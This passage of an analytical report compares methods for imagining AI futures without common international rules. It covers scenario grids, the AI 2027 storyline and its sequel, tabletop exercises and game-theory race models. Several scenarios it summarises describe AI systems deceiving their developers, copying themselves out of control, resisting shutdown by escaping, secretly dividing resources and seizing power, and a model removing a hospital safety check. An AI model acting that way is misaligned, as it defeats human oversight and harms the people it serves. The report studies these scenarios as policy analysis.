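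The arms race rule rests on a substantive but doubtful claim about politics. Governments might start huge AI projects for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons long before AI can do most AI research. In CFG's own arms race scenario, both states launch their projects in 2026, after an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and heavily automated research comes later. The scenario still satisfies the rule because a yes-or-no parameter records whether something happens, not when.

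### From combinations to storylines

After applying the rules, CFG looked for groups of combinations that made up distinct stories and asked which of them policymakers most needed to see. If changing a parameter did not alter the decisions policymakers would face, the team merged that variation into another scenario. It aimed for about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers. This is a sensible limit, but the methodology does not show which of the 210 combinations went into each storyline, so outsiders cannot reproduce the grouping.

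CFG then asked 20 experts in academia, civil society and government for comments (the appendix names 18). It left out people who worked in the AI industry. Structured discussions took place in November 2024, and further comments came in until April 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the finished set of five scenarios, each with two endings.

| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau**: a shortage of good data stalls progress | *A bright winter*: investment collapses, but cheap and modest AI spreads widely | *Decentralised mayhem*: an open-weight model fuels mass cyberattacks |
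| **Big AI**: a few American companies dominate | *The agent economy*: AI agents transform office work, and Europe builds a competitive alternative | *Silicon blackmail*: American companies use Europe's dependence on them to fight regulation |
| **Diplomacy**: an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control | *Licensed utopia*: dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI | *Unstable pause*: limits agreed by the US and China begin to erode |
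| **Arms race**: the US and China start secret state projects | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce |
| **Take-off**: AI takes over AI research | *The cognitive revolution*: people become rich but lose much of their influence | *Loss of control*: AI systems seize power |

Only *Licensed utopia* has an agreement that clearly meets CFG's definition. The other nine endings differ greatly in how much restraint remains. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the weights of large models, but only after the damage is done. In *Unstable pause*, Washington and Beijing restrict the release of more capable models while continuing to develop them internally. By 2031 both governments allow limited research use of the restricted systems, mainly for fear of falling behind. A single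 yes-or-no parameter puts these worlds in the same category as one with no restraint at all.

*Silicon blackmail* is the scenario closest to fragmented governance. The US president bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models and claims the ban applies abroad. The EU responds with surprise audits and heavier penalties. Two large American companies suspend their European operations, and the remaining three lobby for weaker rules by threatening to leave. Although both governments regulate heavily, the companies gain power because the two sets of rules conflict.

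CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about every path. It did add projections of computing power and research automation. Although its analysis used nine parameters, CFG introduces the finished set with only two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Readers therefore get something close to a two-axis grid that does not include the treaty as an axis.

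### The arms race and its two endings

In *Arms race*, CFG imagines how the lack of a treaty could become dangerous. In mid-2026, FrontierAI, a fictional American company, shows the National Security Council its bug-finding model. The president fears that China will pull ahead and secretly brings the three leading American labs together in government data centres with no connection to the internet. China soon finds out, combines its own companies into a state-led consortium and has them stop publishing model weights.

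In 2027, Chinese agents steal several American models with an insider's help, and by June China has caught up. The United States cuts off China's supply of European chipmaking equipment and spare parts, and in February 2028 it attacks the power supply of China's main AI site, which delays the project by a month. In July, China proposes that both countries pause military AI development and links the offer to its actions around Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not reliably check that China was complying.

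One month later the story splits into different endings. In *Hot war*, Chinese troops land in Taiwan. Both sides have largely automated their military command, so retaliation follows within seconds. China hits several American data centres, and the ending stops with the United States warning that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

In *Multipolar world*, China blockades Taiwan instead and threatens nuclear escalation. The two governments then agree to pause some military AI programmes. The United States agrees not to impose further export restrictions on AI hardware, while China lifts key tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories, although nobody can rule out hidden sites. The EU becomes the main enforcer and gains the right to build its own advanced AI, arguing that it cannot monitor what it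 does not understand. The crisis produces some common rules, but they are far from the multilateral agreement in CFG's list.

CFG initially assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict. It added the second ending because some of the experts suggested that governments might be more cautious and settle into a long standoff. CFG kept both endings because they call for different policies. A government that expects *Hot war* might stockpile chips and keep people in charge of its weapons, while one that expects *Multipolar world* might train inspectors and invest in tamper-proof hardware.

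The nine parameters could hardly have produced this split. In both endings the rivalry has escalated, AI has greatly accelerated research, and there is no multilateral treaty. The endings differ in whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it, and CFG had set Taiwan aside as an upstream cause. The consultation filled a real gap, but with a different group of experts, readers might have seen only the ending in war.

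A British example shows how much depends on which developments are grouped into the same scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), builds five scenarios from six uncertainties. It updates an earlier set that CFG cites as another use of morphological analysis. In one scenario, the United States controls access to the most advanced systems, China is close behind, and the resulting arms race pushes safety aside. In the same scenario, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, AI systems have "concealed goals" and significant control over critical systems. CFG mostly puts the arms race and the hidden goals in separate scenarios, so its readers are less likely to plan for both at once.

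### RAND's eight futures

Smaller schemes avoid the problem of selection because they have few enough combinations to write up all of them. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The report sorts these futures by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains.

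| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews and revised them. It chose scenarios for the size of their impact rather than their probability, and it does not claim to cover every possibility. It warns that most interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to technical factors.

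CFG's parameters include both causes and effects, but RAND's second dimension consists entirely of outcomes. The grid therefore cannot explain why the United States gains in one future and loses in another. To address this, RAND follows each story with a list of the assumptions that would have to hold. In the first future, companies and labs in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States still comes out ahead because it remains strong in research and works with its allies to restrict access to chips. American and European regulators also agree on a joint approach that keeps AGI away from their adversaries. The common rules in this future cover only one bloc and are partly meant to hold back the other.

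CFG's parameters don't handle futures like Authoritarian Advantage, in which China dominates AGI, very well. RAND has a different gap. Its team considered a further outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries gain equally at everyone else's expense, but folded it into the first two columns because one side usually gains more. That choice may matter little to American policymakers, but this outcome could be the most important one for Brazil or Indonesia.

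Pavel and his co-authors concede that their two dimensions are "not fully independent". Export controls, for example, can concentrate AGI development in fewer hands, while cheaper training can make it harder for any one country to dominate. The RAND and CFG studies are also not fully independent, because Jeff Alstott of RAND was one of CFG's experts and the RAND team thanks him for supporting its report. Agreement between the two sets of scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had no contact.

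### Three questions, eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who previously built AI systems for the US government, set out their eight worlds in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their three yes-or-no questions concern superintelligence, the ease of copying breakthroughs and China's strategy. If AI is not heading for superintelligence, they expect "bounded and jagged" AI, which eventually hits limits and is much better at some tasks than others.

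| | Hard to copy, China racing | Hard to copy, China not racing | Easy to copy, China racing | Easy to copy, China not racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | World One | World Two | World Three | World Four |
| **Bounded and jagged AI** | World Five | World Six | World Seven | World Eight |

Sullivan and Feldman treat an agreement as something governments might choose once they know which world they are in, and none of the questions is about common rules. In World One, the United States and China could agree to slow down while safety work catches up, but Sullivan and Feldman expect such a deal to be fragile because each side could gain so much by cheating. In World Three, superintelligence would spread quickly, perhaps to terrorists and rogue states. Enforcement would still be difficult, but the shared danger could make a deal more viable. In World Two, the United States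 could slow down on its own because it would have no close rival.

CFG makes the treaty a parameter, so it can show what a world without a treaty might look like, but not which conditions make a treaty more likely. Sullivan and Feldman identify such conditions but don't show what that world might look like. Their argument also suggests that a treaty may be easier to reach when AI is easy to copy, which is far from obvious, since more actors could then break it.

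Two of the eight worlds, World Two and World Four, look unstable. Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back. World Two would then become World One, and by the same logic World Four would become World Three. The pairwise check in morphological analysis would not detect this instability, because American superintelligence and Chinese restraint can coexist for a short time.

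Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the world they find most likely, test each policy in it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the others. Strict export controls, for instance, make sense in World One but could backfire in World Seven, where China can quickly copy American technology and the contest is mainly about whose systems other countries adopt. Unlike CFG, they also want probabilities, and propose that intelligence agencies watch for evidence on each question, such as a change in Chinese investment, and use it to update the odds of all eight worlds.

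## Step-by-step storylines and tabletop exercises

Some researchers write a single future in detail, often month by month, and ask at each step what every actor would do next. Others run tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis as ministers and company heads. Both methods show how one development leads to another, which grids and parameter tables do not. Researchers often combine the two methods, and both resemble Herman Kahn's imaginary crises.

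### One future, written in order

The best-known AI storyline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The team started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and then kept asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

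Writing events in chronological order makes it hard to skip a step. CFG's table of parameters only records, as a yes or no, whether the US lead over China is narrow. In *AI 2027*, China narrows the gap by stealing an American model, so the writers had to work out how. The thieves use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers, copy around 4 per cent of the model from each, and finish in less than two hours. A security specialist can dispute any of these details, which would hardly be possible with a "yes" in a table.

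The main actors are the American and Chinese governments and two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its AI research. It steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By August, AI does most of OpenBrain's research, which the story assumes speeds up progress enormously, and DeepCent is two months behind.

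At this point in *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments could agree on rules. American diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI and note that large data centres are hard to hide. But American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power while China has 10 per cent, and the White House prefers to extend its lead. China has more to gain from a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere", so the lack of rules is mostly an American choice.

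A looser commitment also fails. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the powerful models OpenBrain uses internally.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned (it does not share its developers' goals) and is willing to deceive them. Researchers find evidence of this, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the press. A joint committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is close behind, and the story branches at this decision.

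### Two endings and a late treaty

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor wins the government's trust. Both countries quickly build robots and weapons. When war seems close, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace agreement and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. The treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned systems. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

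In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it has been working against the company. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. The president hands the computing power of other American companies to OpenBrain, which makes up for some of the lost time. The United States ends up with a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's system is still misaligned and betrays its government in return for resources in space. This ending also includes a treaty, and the world eventually unites under a US-led government.

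The lack of agreed rules matters most where the storyline splits into two endings. The committee's main reason to continue is that, without an agreement, any pause helps China. In the slowdown ending, the United States can slow down without a treaty because its lead keeps it from immediately losing. A government without a lead, or one that wrongly believed it had none, would not have that option. The slowdown ending is happy only by comparison, since it leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

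Both endings eventually include a treaty, but only after AI systems have become so capable that people cannot check its terms without the systems' help. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The two endings are therefore not necessarily equally likely.

### What changes when rivals are one month behind

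In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2.

The close race pushes companies to sell powerful models early, because they need revenue and investment. A NeuroMorph model updates a hospital's medication software and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four intensive care patients die. Protests follow, and Congress requires the companies to hand over their best models for national security tests. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent.

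The competitors also give the government an alternative to Agent-4. When the evidence against Agent-4 leaks, NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's model, to test each other. The results are ambiguous but count against Agent-4, and the president has it shut down. The country still has Elara-3, which turns out to be trustworthy, whereas in *AI 2027* shutting down Agent-4 would have left it without a comparable model.

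The sequel's main author expected a close race to have three effects: more pressure to be less cautious, earlier release of powerful models, and more variety among them. He gave little weight to the first, because OpenBrain already devotes only 3 per cent of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*. The other two dominate the story, and both mostly help. The story doesn't show that close races are safe, because he admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. A writer who expected all three companies to fail at alignment could start from the same one-month gap and end with three misaligned systems.

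The sequel changes a second major assumption. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 accepts its shutdown, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw. In the sequel, it resists. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, allies with DeepCent's model, and later releases itself to the whole world. It then offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. Washington responds by offering other countries a share of its computing power if they let American inspectors into their large data centres. More than a dozen, including Brazil and India, refuse because they would still depend on the United States.

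Governance is now dangerously fragmented. One bloc has inspections and the other has Agent-4, and each sees the other's arrangements as a threat. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. The AI systems then arrange a treaty, and governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months to enforce it. The systems also secretly divide up outer space, leaving humanity with a quarter.

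| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | 2026 sequel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest American rivals** | 3–9 months behind | 3–9 months behind | 1 month behind |
| **Agent-4** | Stays in use | Accepts shutdown | Escapes and spreads |
| **Treaty** | Two misaligned systems design it | An obedient American system and a misaligned Chinese one negotiate it | Two misaligned systems and an aligned one negotiate it |
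| **Result** | Almost everyone dies | American-led world government | American-led world government, with three quarters of space lost |

The hospital deaths, the merger and the mutual testing follow fairly directly from the close race. The worldwide release and the confrontation that leads to the treaty depend much more on Agent-4's resistance. Isolating the effect of the one-month gap would require a third version in which the rivals are close and Agent-4 accepts its shutdown. Even that might not isolate it, because the sequel also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government more competent.

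The sequel's author was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending. He tried two alternatives that didn't work, and he does not know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or only his own lack of imagination.

### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, players make the decisions that a storyline writer would have to invent. Each player gets a role with its own interests, such as the head of an AI company or the leader of China. The game is played in turns that each cover a fixed period. The players confer and choose their actions, and an umpire decides what happens, for instance whether an attempted theft succeeds. The umpire describes the new situation before the next turn. Notetakers record the decisions and, ideally, the reasons for them.

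The umpire's beliefs can strongly affect the outcome. If an umpire thinks inspectors will miss hidden data centres, treaties will tend to fail in their games, however well the players negotiate.

Intelligence Rising, one of the older AI games, began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became more structured in 2019. Players act as governments, including those of the United States and China, or as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The organisers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Their main finding was that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between actors with strong incentives to compete. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile, and cyberattacks and sudden crises repeatedly changed the course of games. The organisers concluded that the best chance of a good outcome lies in building trust over years and then agreeing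 on treaties with strong verification.

These findings come from structured interviews with the three lead facilitators. Interviews are weaker evidence than a count of decisions across the 43 games, because people remember dramatic games better than dull ones and facilitators help decide what works in the game. The players' agreements are still notable, since the two governments in *AI 2027* never reach one on their own.

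### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs shorter exercises about near-future crises. Girven, who works on the project, says the centre had run 52 of them by late 2025, using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", held in 2025. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator acted as National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set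 a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players were nearly unable to respond because they did not know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a further Chinese move, perhaps against Taiwan. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they could not do both. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The new US-China incident channel could serve this purpose once the two governments agree on when to use it.

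A second scenario, "Two Moonshots", deals more directly with a race. China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it already has AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found over six runs that players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players' choices also depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. The committee in *AI 2027* faces nearly the same choice, and the split among players suggests that its decision could depend heavily on who sits on it.

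The largest published set of exercises, ten with 119 participants in total, concerns biology and is described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, and a pandemic begins while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them, which is also a debate about how much common rules for AI developers could achieve.

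RAND writes both turns in advance, so no umpire decides the effects of the players' choices. In "Robot Insurgency", the AI agents spread in the second turn regardless of what the players recommended in the first. Using a fixed script makes the runs easy to compare, but they can only show what people would want to do, not whether it would work.

### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance, discussed the scenarios in small groups and then met in a closing session. Nobody was allowed to reveal who said what, so participants could speak freely.

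According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations. They chose five of these as scenarios, preferring extreme cases that governments tend to neglect. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
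|---|---|---|
| **AI Stall** | Hardly better than in 2026, but in wide use | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| **Precarious Precipice** | Very capable, but short of human level in a few key abilities | Countries adopt AI too slowly and fall behind, or too quickly and lose control of decisions |
| **Hypercompetition** | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War |
| **Hyperpower** | One superintelligence that people can control | Lasting tyranny |
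| **Rogue ASI** | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction |

The group on rival state superintelligences compared the situation to the Cold War and feared that a government might misjudge its rival's strength and strike first. It considered export controls necessary but wanted them used carefully. The group on companies expected governments to nationalise the technology once they understood its importance. Even the "AI Stall" group expected security to change completely, simply because many more people would be using AI.

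One group discussed a scenario in which the United States controlled the only superintelligence, and another discussed one in which China did. The first group debated possible benefits but also feared that an adversary would launch a nuclear attack before the American lead grew too large. The second group found no benefits, and some of its members called Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Values and alliances partly explain the difference, but it also reflects who took part, and a workshop in Beijing might well have reached the opposite conclusions.

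In the closing session, several participants asked for early warning based on measurable thresholds, with a planned response to each. One observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors had superintelligence. That observation is hard to reconcile with the workshop's recommendation to limit the spread of systems that could help terrorists build weapons, because wider access reduces the danger of tyranny but increases the danger of misuse.

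Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments will probably need significant international cooperation, including between rivals. The workshop is weak evidence for this, because the organisers selected scenarios with dangers that cross borders, and CIGI's project exists to promote international governance of AI. The participants also did not compare the same world with and without common rules, because the workshop treated such rules as a remedy rather than as one of its three variables. They did not take turns or see the results of their decisions, so the workshop recorded expert opinion rather than behaviour under pressure.

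### Ten steps at 80 per cent

The detail that makes a storyline easy to check also makes it unlikely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the complete story has a chance of about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and many of them surely have a lower probability than that.

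Readers may not notice this, because detail often makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to judge the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to judge the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because every case they were judging includes a break. The invasion gave them a reason to expect one. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* may have a similar effect by making the arms race easier to imagine.

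However, the 11 per cent is only the chance that every step happens as written. If China caught up by designing better chips instead of stealing a model, much of the later story could still happen. If the ten steps were unrelated, about eight of them would come true on average. In a real storyline some steps depend on others, so an early error can invalidate several later steps or none. It is therefore more useful to ask which steps the ending requires.

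Kokotajlo and his co-authors largely accept the objection. They call their task "impossible", compare it to predicting a third world war, and present the story as only one of many possible futures. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They argue that a complete picture reveals questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. Concrete claims also let others disagree in public and later judge who was right. The group offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

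This is a good defence of writing storylines but a weaker defence of the endings. Anyone can check a claim about computing power in 2026, and the group has since graded its early predictions publicly, but almost no evidence available by 2026 could show whether a committee would shut down a dangerous system in late 2027. The story also gives no probability for most of its steps, so nobody can score them.

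### What players can show

Tabletop exercises seem to offer a way to test such a decision, since someone has to make it. Kokotajlo uses them this way. He found the sequel's sudden treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but took it seriously because similar things often happen in his group's exercises. That is some evidence that the treaty is not absurd, but it is not independent, because the same group writes the stories and runs the exercises.

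The players are also rarely the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. In the four runs of "Robot Insurgency", current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of them were in a single run. Another run had one official among 12 players, most of them junior analysts. Even a former deputy secretary plays for only two hours, with no staff and nothing at stake. Players may accept risks that a real president would avoid, or agree to a compromise that no parliament would ratify. If 7 games out of 10 end in a treaty, that does not mean a real crisis has a 70 per cent chance of ending in one.

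Some findings depend less on who plays. The four groups in "Robot Insurgency" had very different members, but all of them wanted a back channel to China and found that their options conflicted as long as they did not know who had attacked. A president would face the same conflict. The groups' agreement on the back channel is less significant than it seems, because they all worked from the same script, and its second turn made cooperation the obvious choice.

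Girven says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict events, and they are much better suited to improving preparedness. They can reveal that a government has no list of systems to shut down, or no safe way to talk to its allies if the networks fail. They are least informative about how the other side would act. The "Robot Insurgency" players all acted as American officials, so the runs produced no evidence on how China would respond to the back channel the players wanted.

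## What the scenarios assume about states, companies and their incentives

Scenarios about AI without common rules usually focus on the United States, China and a few AI companies. Writers have to decide what these actors want and how much danger they will accept to get it, and the ending often follows from that decision. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful here because writers must state such assumptions to build a model.

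### Who counts as an actor

*AI 2027* has two governments and two main companies, and CFG's *Arms race* scenario soon merges the companies into state projects. Formal models are even narrower. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has only two players, the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and assume that each government guides its companies' choices, though they acknowledge that in reality states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races.

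Scenarios that model AI development as a race between the United States and China leave out almost everyone else. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Either could slow both countries, but neither can act in a two-player model. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) discusses how Europe could both compete and cooperate with China while depending less on foreign technology. Scenarios written outside the two leading countries tend to include more participants, as in CFG's *Silicon blackmail*, where Brussels is one of the main actors.

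Treating a country as a single actor hides disagreements that could decide the outcome. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, players who all acted as American officials disagreed about whether to hold China back or seek an understanding with it. China is not obviously more united. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among its AI companies. When one of them, DeepSeek, took outside investment in 2026, observers expected a state chip fund to lead the round. Instead, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan, nearly half the total, and kept control of the company's direction, according to the South China Morning Post.

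Leaders of the same company can disagree about how fast to pursue AGI. Abraham and her co-authors cite Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has urged caution because society may not be ready for AGI.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the classic model of an AI race, in which *n* teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

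Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 2, the possible gap in skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

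Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs ε/*n*.

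The gain and the loss balance when the level of safety, *s*, equals µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), which falls to zero once µ reaches *en*. Safety decreases as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) increases.

In a second version, each team knows only its own capability. In a third, all capabilities are public, and the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, because the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake it that it would rather lose. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that means a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk of disaster. For µ = 2, the formulas give these average risks:

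| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

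The other patterns have exceptions. When skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. For two teams with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this version and a weak team rarely beats four others.

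The information result is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty. Inspectors would have to learn how far each side had got, and if the treaty then collapsed, the rivals would have the knowledge that makes a race most dangerous. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because it makes trust and agreement harder, as Armstrong and his co-authors note.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the race then ends, which probably makes it too optimistic. In reality, the company in third place can also release a dangerous AI model, even a year after somebody else has "won".

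### Games between Washington and Beijing

Root starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other chooses, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In Root's version, cooperation between the United States and China brings the highest economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds of play, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology to others. Even then, the cooperation concerns nonproliferation. The two rivals would share a rule that keeps the technology from everyone else, which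 countries such as Brazil or India would have little reason to welcome.

Repetition makes things worse in Root's model, although in game theory it often helps. If nobody knows which round will be the last, patient players can cooperate for fear of later punishment. Abraham and her co-authors explain why this result does not automatically apply to AGI. They treat AGI as a single event that ends the game, so a country that cheats at the right moment may never be punished.

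Their model shows more exactly when cooperation is possible. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country rushes, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A careful country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that rushes. Rushing against a careful rival therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries rush.

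If *c* is greater, it becomes stable for both countries to be careful, but it is also still stable for both to rush. Because *c* is the same whether one country rushes or both do, a country whose rival is already rushing can't reduce it by being careful, and would only lower its own chance of coming first. The countries then have to convince each other that they will be careful, which is why Abraham and her co-authors emphasize verification so heavily.

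When the countries choose again in every round, cooperation also depends on how soon they expect AGI. If it is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the profits from ordinary AI matter more. The countries can then sustain cooperation by threatening to answer any cheating by rushing forever, if mutual care is more profitable in the meantime than mutual haste. A government that thinks AGI is a year away has little reason to value those profits, so a belief in short timelines can itself weaken cooperation.

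### How one percentage point can start a race

An invented example shows how sensitive these results are. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0, while a disaster subtracts 100 from both developers' payoffs. A careful winner has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner 25 per cent. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time.

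A fast developer with a careful rival wins in 90 per cent of cases, and its average result from winning is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. In the other 10 per cent, the rival wins and the fast developer's average result is −5 because of the small risk of disaster. Its payoff is therefore 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 5 = 44.5. The table gives the payoffs when a fast winner's risk of disaster is 25 per cent and when it is 30 per cent.

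| Own choice | Rival careful (25%) | Rival fast (25%) | Rival careful (30%) | Rival fast (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
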